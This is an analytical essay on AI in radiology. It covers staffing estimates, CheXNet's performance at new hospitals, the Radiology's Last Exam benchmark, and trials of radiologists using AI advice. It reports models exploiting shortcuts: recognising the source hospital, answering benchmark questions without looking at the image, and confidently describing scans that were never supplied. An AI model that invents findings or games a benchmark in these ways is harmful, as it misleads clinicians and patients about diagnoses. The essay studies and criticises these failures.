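
The effect of AI on staffing depends heavily on how much of their time radiologists spend reading scans. The most quoted figure is 36 percent, from a 2012 study of three hospitals.

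The study covered only three hospitals in 2012, before large numbers of radiologists worked from home. Its definition is also narrow, since it counts only direct interpretation of images. In the British census, consultants spend 48 percent of their time on reporting, a broader category made up of 31 percent alone and 17 percent with a trainee. Another 16 percent goes to meetings where specialists discuss patients together, and 10 percent to advising other doctors and checking their requests. An earlier review of English job plans found an average of 45 percent for reporting, but individual plans ranged from under 10 percent to over 80 percent.

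Radiologists who work for remote reading companies do little besides read images, so 36 percent is far too low for them. In RadBoard's analysis, nearly half of the jobs at radiology groups owned by private equity firms could be done entirely remotely, compared with 13 percent at hospital systems. The 36 percent figure is reasonable for a teaching hospital but a poor estimate for the profession as a whole.

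### A staffing calculation

If radiologists spend a share *r* of their time reading scans, AI removes a fraction *k* of that reading time, and the number of cases grows by a fraction *g*, a hospital needs (1 + *g*) × (1 − *r* × *k*) times as many radiologists as before.

If reading takes 36 percent of the time and AI halves it, time per case falls by 18 percent. With 25 percent more cases, a hospital with 100 radiologists would need two or three more (1.25 × 0.82 = 1.025), even though AI has halved the reading time. If AI removes 90 percent of the reading time, time per case falls by 32 percent, close to the 33 percent that Langlotz projected by adding up separate tools. The same hospital would then need about 15 fewer radiologists (1.25 × 0.68 = 0.85).

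The result changes a great deal with the share of time spent reading.

| Share of time spent reading | Staff needed if AI halves reading time | Staff needed if AI removes 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 36 percent (three hospitals, 2012) | 1.03 | 0.85 |
| 48 percent (British consultants, 2025) | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 100 percent (a purely remote reader) | 0.63 | 0.13 |

*Old staff = 1; cases grow by 25 percent.*

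The formula assumes that AI works on every kind of scan and that checking its output takes no time beyond what *k* already includes. It also assumes that the growth in cases is independent of AI and that the mix of cases stays the same. Its most questionable assumption is that all the other work grows in step with the number of scans. Phone calls to surgeons may well, but teaching depends on the number of trainees. If none of the other work grows, the hospital in the first example needs 0.64 + (0.36 × 0.5 × 1.25), or about 0.87 of its old staff, so it loses 13 jobs instead of gaining two or three. The actual result is probably between these two.

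Britain's existing shortage would absorb part of any fall in demand for radiologists. The College estimates that Britain has 68 percent of the consultants it needs. According to the second row of the table, if cases grew by 25 percent and AI removed 90 percent of reading time, British hospitals would need 71 percent as many consultants as they need now. Today's consultants could then nearly cover the work, and none would need to be laid off. Stephen Harden, the College's president, says in AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief* that "AI does not mean we need fewer doctors". That is fair for the software hospitals have now, but if software removed most of the reading, there would be little case for hiring another 2,300 consultants.

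### Did AI create the demand?

Some writers argue that AI has added to radiologists' work rather than cost them their jobs. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that AI tools have helped increase demand by making imaging cheaper and faster. Mousa concludes that "the better the machines, the busier radiologists have become", and calls the mechanism the Jevons paradox: when something gets cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total spending on it rises.

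Mousa's precedent is the switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year of the change. In departments that digitised, the typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient discharged from the emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. Imaging per insured American patient rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, without a matching rise in visits to doctors, and no radiologists lost their jobs. Scanners also improved in those years, so digital images don't account for all of these changes. But the data match the steps of Mousa's argument, in which faster reading shortens waits and doctors then order more imaging.

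The same steps are hard to find for AI. Radiologists at Davenport's sites read no more examinations per day than before, and waits for results have lengthened. Imaging was growing long before modern AI, and Davenport's team found that it returned to its earlier growth rate after the pandemic. The simpler explanation is that doctors ordered more scans for reasons unrelated to AI, and hospitals used too little AI to offset the extra work.

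A better test would compare practices that adopted AI with similar practices that didn't, before and after adoption. The American workforce figures can't provide one, because they don't record which practices use AI. The British census allows only a rough comparison. Every hospital in Northern Ireland uses AI for something, compared with 38 percent of Scotland's health boards, yet both have a 28 percent shortage of consultants. Northern Ireland has lost seven full-time posts since 2020, while Scotland's workforce has grown by 3 percent a year. This is weak evidence against the idea that AI creates jobs, because the two health services differ in many other ways. It is more telling that none of Northern Ireland's department heads reported that AI had changed radiologists' workload.

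There is some sign that using AI to speed up scanners induces demand. Of the British departments with such tools, 32 percent said their workload had gone up, about twice as many as said it had gone down. The College attributes the increase to faster scanners producing more images to read. But only 41 percent of departments knew they had this kind of AI, so only about one department in eight reported an increase from it.

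AI can also make work for radiologists without adding scans, because somebody has to check its output. Moriarity, a radiologist who heads a practice in Grand Rapids, Michigan, told Issue Number One in *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026), "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI." A British radiologist complained in the census that AI slows down stroke reports, since it is often wrong and the report then has to explain why. Among departments that use AI to help interpret images, 15 percent said it had increased their workload and 13 percent said it had reduced it. This extra work raises the need for radiologists a little, but it comes from the software's mistakes, which better software would make less often.

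## How well AI reads scans on its own

In November 2017, a year after Hinton's forecast, a Stanford group that included Curtis Langlotz and Andrew Ng presented CheXNet, a program that it said could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". CheXNet became the best-known early test of how well AI reads scans on its own, and its later history shows why outscoring radiologists can mean less than it seems to.

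### CheXNet's lead on pneumonia

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained CheXNet, a 121-layer neural network, on almost 99,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Four Stanford radiologists, with 4 to 28 years of experience, then labelled 420 other X-rays from the same collection. The team had no independent confirmation of which patients had pneumonia, so it scored CheXNet against each of the four radiologists, and each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet.

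The measure was the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of a reader's flags that are correct. If two readers each flag 100 images and have 40 in common, the F1 score is 0.40. CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, although the best radiologist scored 0.442.

All of these scores are low. The F1 score between two readers is the same whichever one is treated as correct, so the published averages imply that pairs of radiologists scored only about 0.37 against each other. CheXNet agreed with the radiologists a little more than they agreed among themselves. That is an achievement, but a reader can do it by reliably giving the typical opinion, which may be wrong.

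Pneumonia was also an awkward choice of disease because doctors don't diagnose it from an image alone. *CheXpert* (2019), which describes a later Stanford collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, calls it "a clinical diagnosis", and symptoms such as fever and a cough matter a great deal. The radiologists in the CheXNet test had no patient history and saw only the front view, and Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged that both restrictions probably lowered the radiologists' scores.

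The training data had problems too. Software had extracted the NIH labels from old radiology reports. These labels often reduce an uncertain finding to a yes or no, according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner looked through about 700 images from two public collections and found problems including "hidden stratification", where one label covers groups of patients with medically important differences.

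A year later the same group ran a better test. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) used the majority vote of three chest specialists as the answer key and compared a new version of the program with nine other radiologists, three of them trainees. The measure this time was the AUC, the probability that a reader ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On pneumonia the program scored 0.851 and the radiologists 0.823, a difference that could be chance. Of the 14 findings, the program was better on one, level on ten and worse on three, including emphysema, where it scored 0.704 and the radiologists 0.911. The program read the 420 images in 1.5 minutes, while the radiologists took 240 minutes on average.

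### Accuracy at a new hospital

Both Stanford tests used images from the institution that had supplied the training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on images from other institutions. Their dataset contained 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

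| Trained on images from | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Given one image with pneumonia and one without, the Mount Sinai model ranked them correctly about 80 times in 100 on Mount Sinai's own images and 72 times in 100 on the NIH's. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the smaller drops there could be due to chance, but the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in the share of pairs ranked correctly is too large to be.

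The score of 0.931 was misleadingly high. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1 percent of the NIH ones, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have scored 0.861 without any examination of the lungs. A network can easily do this, because Zech and colleagues found that one could identify the source hospital more than 99.9 percent of the time. When they tested the combined model on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The model scored lower in Indiana mainly because it could no longer gain from guessing the hospital, not because it had become much worse at finding pneumonia.

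The team tested this explanation by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well on scans from Indiana as on scans from the hospitals it was trained on. When the rates differed tenfold, its score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana.

Some losses are larger, up to the 20 percentage points Mousa reports. But these experiments are eight years old and used a network that is tiny by current standards. They show how the loss can arise but don't measure its size in the products hospitals buy in 2026. They also suggest that better training data can reduce the loss, so poor transfer may not be a permanent reason to keep a human reader.

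### Radiology's Last Exam

CheXNet could answer only the questions it was trained on. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 will try to interpret any image, and patients and doctors already send them scans. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested these models on cases that separate experts from beginners.

The team at Ashoka University collected cases from radiologists at several institutions, and two experienced radiologists chose 50 of them: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Each case had one unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image provided. The team kept the set private so no company could train on it, and gave every model the same instruction to name the single most specific diagnosis. An exact answer earned one point, and a partly correct answer earned half a point.

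| Reader | Date of test or report | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four board-certified radiologists | September 2025 | 83% |
| Four radiology trainees | September 2025 | 45% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | August 2025 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | August 2025 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, web version | November 2025 | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, extended reasoning, average of three runs | November 2025 | 57% |

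Longer reasoning barely helped GPT-5. At its highest reasoning setting, it took about 66 seconds per case instead of 10 and scored 26 percent instead of 25. Many of its mistakes came from misperceiving the image. It missed a swelling at the lower end of a ureter, the tube from kidney to bladder, and reported cysts in normal kidneys. On one chest X-ray, it correctly described over-inflated lungs but then called the image normal.

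The last two rows come from *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), a rerun of the same 50 cases three months after the team tested GPT-5. The best score had nearly doubled. Gemini 3 Pro recognised an appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for an obstruction caused by one section of bowel sliding into the next.

The claim that Gemini 3 Pro overtook the trainees is less certain than the title suggests. In the original paper, the trainees' score is 45 percent overall, but 57 percent on CT, 58 percent on MRI and 53 percent on X-rays. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so at least one of these figures is wrong. If the breakdown is right, the trainees scored about 56 percent and Gemini 3 Pro roughly matched them. Either way, it scored far below the radiologists.

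Format makes a large difference. AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* describes a study that compared models with two senior radiologists on quiz cases from the RSNA's annual meetings. OpenAI's o1, an older model than GPT-5, got 59 percent on these exam-format questions, which Datta and colleagues note was statistically level with the experts.

### Why equal accuracy can give unequal scores

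The second version of the exam, from July 2026, has 200 cases and has tested 16 models. Readers now rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 and may say "I don't know". At full confidence, a correct answer earns full points and a wrong one loses the same number, while "I don't know" scores zero. Claude Fable 5 scored 758 to the radiologists' 988.7, and Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched them on plain accuracy.

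The maximum score is 2,000 points across 200 cases, so a correct answer at full confidence must be worth ten points. Suppose each step down in confidence lowers the stake by 2.5 points, and a radiologist and a model each get six of ten cases right.

| | Radiologist | Points | Model | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 4 | 5 | +50 | 6 | +60 |
| Right, confidence 2 | 1 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
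| Wrong, confidence 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −20 |
| Wrong, confidence 2 | 1 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, confidence 1 | 1 | −2.5 | 1 | −2.5 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total out of 100** | | **47.5** | | **37.5** |

Both readers are right 60 percent of the time, but the model loses 20 points on two confident mistakes. Over 200 cases, these invented readers would score 950 and 750, not far from the real results. A model with the same accuracy that answered every case at full confidence would get 120 right and 80 wrong, for only 400 points. It would need almost 75 percent accuracy to match the radiologists.

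Several models would have scored much better if they had guessed less, according to the research team. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models trained for medicine guessed the most. The Decoder reports that they attempted nearly every case and were often wrong. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to pass to a human. This ability matters for the joint-accuracy claim because a hospital can divide cases between software and radiologists only if the software can identify the ones it is likely to get wrong.

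The scoring rule, though, reflects a judgment about how much each error matters, and no hospital would set its threshold the same way. A fully confident answer raises the expected score whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right, and the rule as reported penalizes a missed cancer the same as a missed harmless cyst.

Gemini 3 Pro trailed radiologists by at least 26 points on the first version but almost matched their accuracy on the second. Unless Google improved the model in the meantime, the change must have come from the new cases, the new panel or the new rules. One likely reason is the "I don't know" option. If it counts as a miss, careful radiologists lose accuracy by using it, while a model that guesses gets some cases right by luck. The near-tie is therefore weaker evidence of progress than the improvement from 30 percent to 51 or 57 percent, which different models made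 on identical cases.

The July ranking came out before GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, none of which has a widely reported radiology score yet. Scores rose quickly in late 2025, so 758 is better read as a minimum for late 2026 than as the current level.

### Specialised models

Not all specialised software does as badly as the medical models did on Radiology's Last Exam. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), published in July by the model's developer, tested models on practice papers for the exam that British radiologists must pass. No general-purpose model and no version of MedGemma, Google's open medical model, passed any of the 70 papers in one part of the exam or any of the 16 in another. The company attributes its own model's better results to radiology-specific training. It chose the test and checked some of the pass marks with its own radiologists, so an outside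 evaluation would be more convincing.

Independent researchers have found weaker results for chest X-ray models as a group. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (June 2026), three radiologists were more accurate than every system on a balanced set of questions. The systems scored between 50 and 73 percent, and some of them answered without using the X-ray.

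### Describing X-rays that nobody supplied

In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford examined that last problem in *Mirage*. They asked models questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60 percent of the time on average. With the extra instructions that testers commonly add, most did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. Mohammad Asadi told Live Science that the models "could make very rare, very specific things up" (*AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*).

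The team asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose each of several kinds of non-existent image, and it reported illness far more often than a normal result. If a scan fails to upload, such a model might report a tumour instead of asking for the file. Software, as well as a human, could guard against this error. In a companion study on heart images, the team added software that compares a model's answers with and without the image, and the false descriptions disappeared.

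Across six widely used benchmarks, four leading models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy when the team removed the images. The team then trained a small text-only model on questions and answers from ReXVQA, the largest chest X-ray question set, without the X-rays. The model learned patterns in how the questions were written, and on held-out questions it beat every leading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

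That experiment is the strongest part of the study, since a program that has never processed an X-ray can't be better than a radiologist at reading them. The 70 to 80 percent figure should be treated with more caution because it includes lucky guesses. The radiology test, one of the six, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 75 percent with images would keep two-thirds of its score by guessing at random.

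The team's proposed remedy has a similar weakness. It deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image, which removed about three-quarters of the questions in three tests. On one of them, a microscopy test, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent, below the 20 percent that random guessing would get on its five-option questions. Deleting the questions that models guessed correctly leaves those they guessed wrong, which makes the models look worse than they are. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute, and they don't claim that models never use images.

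A model can sometimes score well without reading the scan, and how much this undermines a score depends on the test. In the first version of Radiology's Last Exam, every case had the same wording and no answer options, and the images were private. A model that ignored the image would have had almost no information to use, so Gemini 3 Pro's 51 percent must come mostly from the scans. High scores on public multiple-choice sets are much less trustworthy. CheXNet received no text, but the rebuilt version still used a shortcut, because it learned to recognise hospitals.

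### What the tests leave out

Even a sound test of this kind measures only part of the job. Datta and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so the radiologists' score of 83 percent doesn't show how often they are right on an ordinary day, and GPT-5's 30 percent may understate how it would do on routine scans. Every case also had a diagnosis to find, so the exam can't measure specificity, which matters most in screening. Much of the evidence on standalone reading has this limitation, except in breast screening, where researchers have run randomised trials.

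Testing on single images also simplifies the task, because finding the slice that matters is part of reading a CT, and whoever chose the image for the test has already done that part. Some newer evaluations avoid this. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (November 2026) compares a specialised brain-imaging model with GPT-5.4 and others, and gives the models that read flat images every slice of each scan in order.

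The two CheXNet tests and the first version of Radiology's Last Exam left out patient history and earlier scans. The exam also excluded cases that needed more than one type of scan to settle. Adding the history and earlier scans might have favoured radiologists in 2017, since they use them every day and the software could accept only an image. Harrison.ai's software now uses both, so a fair comparison would give the radiologist and the software the patient's whole file.

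## Experiments on radiologists reading with AI

Most studies of AI in radiology test the software alone rather than how radiologists use it, according to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026). The joint-accuracy claim therefore rests on a few experiments and on arguments like Langlotz's lung-nodule example, in which an AI finds 95 percent of nodules and radiologists find 90 percent.

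### What the pair gains and loses

If the radiologist's misses are unrelated to the AI's, the pair finds 995 out of 1,000 nodules. The AI marks 950, and the radiologist finds 45 of the 50 that the AI misses.

That total holds only if she accepts all 950 of the AI's correct marks. But the AI also marks spots that aren't nodules, so she has to judge each mark, and she will sometimes dismiss a real nodule. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that there are ways to get radiologists to keep the AI's correct results and reject only its mistakes, but that doing so is "not necessarily easy".

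Suppose she wrongly dismisses 5 percent of the AI's 950 correct marks. On average she keeps 902.5 and adds her own 45, so the pair finds 947.5 nodules, or 94.75 percent, which is 2.5 fewer than the AI would have found alone.

A radiologist can do this without being careless. Alone, she would have missed 10 percent of those 950 nodules, or 95. With the AI, she accepts its advice on about half of those 95 and misses the rest. Her detection rate is now almost 5 percentage points higher than it was alone, and slightly lower than the software's. A manufacturer that compared radiologists with and without the tool, but not with the software alone, would report a clear success.

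The result also depends on how often the radiologist and the AI miss the same nodules. If the radiologist finds a share *f* of the nodules the AI missed and dismisses a share *d* of the AI's correct marks, the pair finds 0.95 × (1 − *d*) + 0.05 × *f* of all the nodules.

| Share of the AI's misses that she finds | She dismisses no correct marks | She dismisses 1 percent | She dismisses 5 percent |
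|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent (unrelated misses) | 99.5% | 98.55% | 94.75% |
| 50 percent | 97.5% | 96.55% | 92.75% |
| 10 percent (mostly the same misses) | 95.5% | 94.55% | 90.75% |

The AI makes 19 correct marks for every nodule it misses, so the pair finds more nodules than the AI alone only if *d* is less than *f* divided by 19. A radiologist who finds 90 percent of the AI's misses must therefore dismiss less than about 4.7 percent of its correct marks, and one who finds only 10 percent must dismiss less than about 0.5 percent. If the AI finds 99 percent of nodules, even a radiologist who finds 90 percent of the rest must dismiss less than about 0.9 percent of the correct marks.

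Langlotz's figures cover only sensitivity. Dismissing the AI's marks also removes false alarms, so a radiologist working with AI may find slightly fewer nodules than the AI alone but still do better overall if they correctly clear many more healthy patients. Researchers have to observe radiologists to learn how often they dismiss good advice and accept bad advice, because these rates can't be calculated from Langlotz's figures.

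### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran the most thorough test so far. The team included Pranav Rajpurkar, who had led the CheXNet study. Most of the 227 radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 were on the staff of a Vietnamese hospital group. They read chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients under four conditions:

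- the X-ray alone
- the X-ray with the AI's predictions
- the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, meaning the ordering doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results
- the X-ray with both

The AI came from Stanford's CheXpert project. It used only the image and gave a probability that each finding was present. The radiologists studied 50 sample X-rays with the AI's output and had to pass a short test on the instructions before they began. For each patient, they used a slider to give the probability of each finding and recommended for or against follow-up.

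Radiologists vary widely in skill, so the team mainly compared each radiologist's own readings across conditions. In the first of three designs, 159 radiologists each read 60 different patients, 15 under each condition. In the second, the 33 Vietnamese radiologists each read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, the remaining 35 each read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

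Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the team measured accuracy as agreement with five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital. The specialists read every X-ray with the clinical history, and a finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50 percent. The main analysis covers two broad categories, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

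The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than 78 percent of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' estimates reached 0.88, so the radiologists had information that the AI lacked.

Showing radiologists the AI's predictions produced no such gain. Without AI or history, a radiologist's probability was on average 0.226 away from the experts' answer, where 0 means certain and right and 1 means certain and wrong. With the AI, this gap was 0.003 larger, a difference well within the range of chance. The radiologists' estimates did move 18 percent closer to the AI's, so they hadn't ignored it, and only 16 percent of them rated it inaccurate in a closing survey. They also took about 4 percent longer per patient with the AI. A cash bonus for accuracy, offered to some of them, made no clear difference.

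The evidence that the AI outperformed most of the radiologists is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help them. When the team judged accuracy against the average opinion of the other participants instead of the Mount Sinai experts, the share of radiologists the AI beat fell from 78 percent to between 43 and 48 percent. But the average effect of showing radiologists the AI's predictions was small under every standard the team tried, ranging from a 3 percent improvement to a 9 percent worsening.

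The experiment is also older than its latest version suggests. The registry entry, Agarwal's *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dates the trial to the first half of 2022, and the AI is from 2019. How radiologists responded to that AI matters more today than how accurate it was.

### Why good advice didn't help

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. Seeing the AI's prediction brought radiologists' assessments closer to the experts' when the AI gave a finding a probability below 20 percent, but moved them further away when the probability was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who were already correctly confident that a finding was absent less accurate.

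More information shouldn't make a reader worse on average, because a reader who weighs evidence correctly can ignore a useless prediction. Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark from this idea by estimating what an ideal Bayesian reader, who updates probabilities exactly as the evidence warrants, would conclude from a radiologist's unaided estimate and the AI's prediction. They then compared that conclusion with what the radiologist reported.

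Their model works with the logarithm of the odds:

log odds after advice = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds before advice)

An ideal reader has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the evidence the AI adds to what she already knows. In this model, automation neglect means *b* is smaller than *d*, so the reader gives the AI too little weight compared with her own opinion. Automation bias is the opposite. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88.

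Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an opacity at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI supplies evidence that should multiply the odds by four. Her estimate should rise to 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1. With the estimated weights, the AI's evidence multiplies the odds by only about 1.4, and she ends up at roughly 30 percent.

Automation neglect reduces the benefit of good advice, but it can't explain why advice did harm, because a radiologist who adjusts an assessment too little in the right direction still does better than one who doesn't adjust it at all. The harm came from a second error, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. The radiologist and the AI examine the same image, so much of their evidence overlaps, but the radiologists responded as if the AI's advice were an independent opinion.

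For example, suppose 15 percent of patients have an opacity and the AI gives one patient a 30 percent chance of having one. That is twice the usual rate, so the score alone is a reason for more suspicion. But the radiologist has already noticed a faint shadow and put the chance at 60 percent. If the AI usually gives much higher scores to real opacities that look like this, its score is a reason to lower her estimate. If she treats the score as independent of what she saw, she raises her estimate instead.

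The team sorted the readings by whether the AI's number alone was a good guide to what the radiologist should learn from it.

| The AI's number, taken by itself | Share of readings | Observed change in the gap | Change for an ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points the right way, and not too strongly | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Points the right way, but too strongly | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
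| Points the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |
| Weighted average | 100% | +0.002 | −0.077 |

*A negative number means closer agreement with the experts.*

The large gain in a quarter of the readings offsets small losses in the rest. An ideal reader would have gained in all three groups and closed about a third of the gap, so the radiologists could have gained substantially.

The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. People are often poor at stating probabilities, so the team also ran the model after correcting each radiologist's estimates to match how often the finding was present. The weights were then almost equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own view, but this version fitted the data less well. The model that treats the two opinions as independent still fitted best. The team had not registered this part of the analysis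 in advance.

The software may also have caused some of the harm. Its predicted probabilities averaged about 31 percent, while the experts found the abnormality in about 15 percent of cases. A radiologist who took a prediction of 30 percent at face value could easily have become more worried without reason. If so, better-calibrated software would remove part of the harm even if radiologists used it the same way.

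However, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect. Participants kept giving weight to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

### What the patient's history added

Half of the conditions included clinical history, so the experiment also measured the value of one kind of contextual judgment. With the history, the average gap fell 4 percent, from 0.226 to 0.217. The drop was unlikely to be due to chance, and Agarwal and colleagues take it as evidence that radiologists had useful information that the AI didn't.

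It is a small effect, and it depends on how one measures it.

| How the team measured accuracy | Effect of history on the gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | −0.009 | 0.004 |
| Against other participants who had the history | −0.014 | 0.004 |
| Only cases where the experts' average was clearly above or below 50 percent | −0.004 | 0.004 |
| After correcting the radiologists' stated probabilities | −0.002 | 0.003 |
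| Against other participants who did not have the history | +0.003 | 0.004 |

The last three effects are too small to distinguish from zero. The Mount Sinai experts had the patients' histories when they set the standard, so participants who read the same notes may have agreed with them more for that reason alone. It is also possible that the notes help with diagnosis, and that a standard set without them is worse and hides the benefit. The data can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows which patients truly had the disease.

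The history did not help radiologists decide when to overrule the AI, contrary to what defenders of human oversight would expect. The AI's effect was practically the same with the history as without it.

The experiment probably understates the value of context, because none of the patients had an earlier X-ray and the radiologists couldn't check whether a spot was new or phone the doctor who had ordered the image. But the software wasn't given the patients' histories either. US privacy law requires someone to review medical notes by hand before researchers can release them, which made it hard to assemble enough text to train an AI. Harrison.ai's report-drafting tool now takes the history as an input. The 4 percent therefore measures how much the notes help a radiologist, and it doesn't show that only a radiologist can use them.

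### Which radiologists gain

The AI helped 48 percent of the radiologists and made the others no better or worse. If hospitals could predict who benefits, they could give the AI to those radiologists and let the rest read alone.

In 2024, Feiyang Yu and colleagues published the first attempt to predict how much AI helps a given radiologist. Studying 140 of the participants, they reported in Nature Medicine that neither a radiologist's experience nor their accuracy without AI reliably predicted the benefit. This was surprising because weaker readers have more errors to correct.

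Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the public version of the data with all 227 radiologists and added calibration, which here means how closely a person's average confidence matches their accuracy. A radiologist who is right 90 percent of the time and 90 percent confident on average is well calibrated. One who is equally accurate but 99 percent confident on average is overconfident and may reject good advice.

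Accuracy alone again predicted little about how much radiologists gained from the AI. But among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those who were less accurate by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between people) gained 0.69 percentage points more. Radiologists who were better calibrated by one standard deviation gained 0.49 points more than others who were equally accurate. This would explain the earlier result if weaker radiologists also tend to misjudge their own ability, so the two effects partly cancel.

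Neither effect is large enough to guide a hospital's decisions. Average accuracy rose from 90.1 percent to 90.6 percent with AI. Adding the two effects to that average gain gives about 1.7 percentage points for a radiologist who is both weaker and better calibrated than most. The calibration effect also weakens under other reasonable definitions of calibration, and it could be due to chance when Martin uses a standard measure that compares confidence with accuracy in ten separate bands.

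The 90 percent figure also needs care because Martin's analysis covers 15 findings, most of them absent in most patients. At the frequencies Agarwal and colleagues report, a reader who always answered "absent" would be right about 94 percent of the time, more often than the radiologists were with or without AI. An average gain of half a point could come from fewer false alarms, with no improvement in finding disease.

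### Other teams of humans and AI

The pattern seen with chest X-rays also appears in other fields. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, humans working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small difference. MIT Sloan, the business school where the three work, reports that the combinations often fell short in making decisions and showed more promise in creative work.

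This comparison is demanding. As in the nodule example, a team can do worse than the AI alone and still do much better than the human alone. Using the better of the two measured solo scores also slightly favours the solo side, because chance inflates the higher score. But this is the right comparison for the joint-accuracy claim, which requires the pair to beat both the human and the AI.

Combinations of humans and AI did better on tasks where humans alone outperformed the AI. If people add most when they outperform the AI, their contribution should shrink as the AI improves, which is a reason to doubt that the joint-accuracy claim will keep holding. But the experiments are all at least three years old, and most of today's AI is much more capable, so they can't show whether that contribution has shrunk.

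A reply, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), argues that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn how to work with the AI. People need feedback to learn when to trust it. This objection applies to the radiology experiment, in which participants saw 50 sample predictions but, as far as the published instructions show, never found out which of their own readings were right.

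Practice alone doesn't seem to make radiologists better at using AI. The Vietnamese radiologists used the AI in four sessions over at least six weeks, and its effect on their accuracy didn't improve from one session to the next. These experiments didn't test whether radiologists would learn from months of use with regular feedback. Such learning is the most plausible way for the joint-accuracy claim to hold up better than these results suggest.

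The reply also points out that combinations often succeed when a formula merges two independent judgments and neither side has to weigh the other's advice. The radiology data fit this, since the formula reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone.

*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing such a gain with radiologists. Eleven consultant radiologists in London examined MRI scans of brain tumours taken without contrast dye and predicted whether the tumour would light up with dye. The team checked these predictions against later scans with dye, a better standard than expert opinion. Each radiologist read 100 cases with and without the AI's prediction. The team also tried the reverse, in which the AI made the final prediction using the radiologist's prediction and confidence.

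| Who made the final decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.698 |
| Radiologist with the AI's advice | 0.743 |
| AI alone | 0.824 |
| AI with the radiologist's input | 0.841 |

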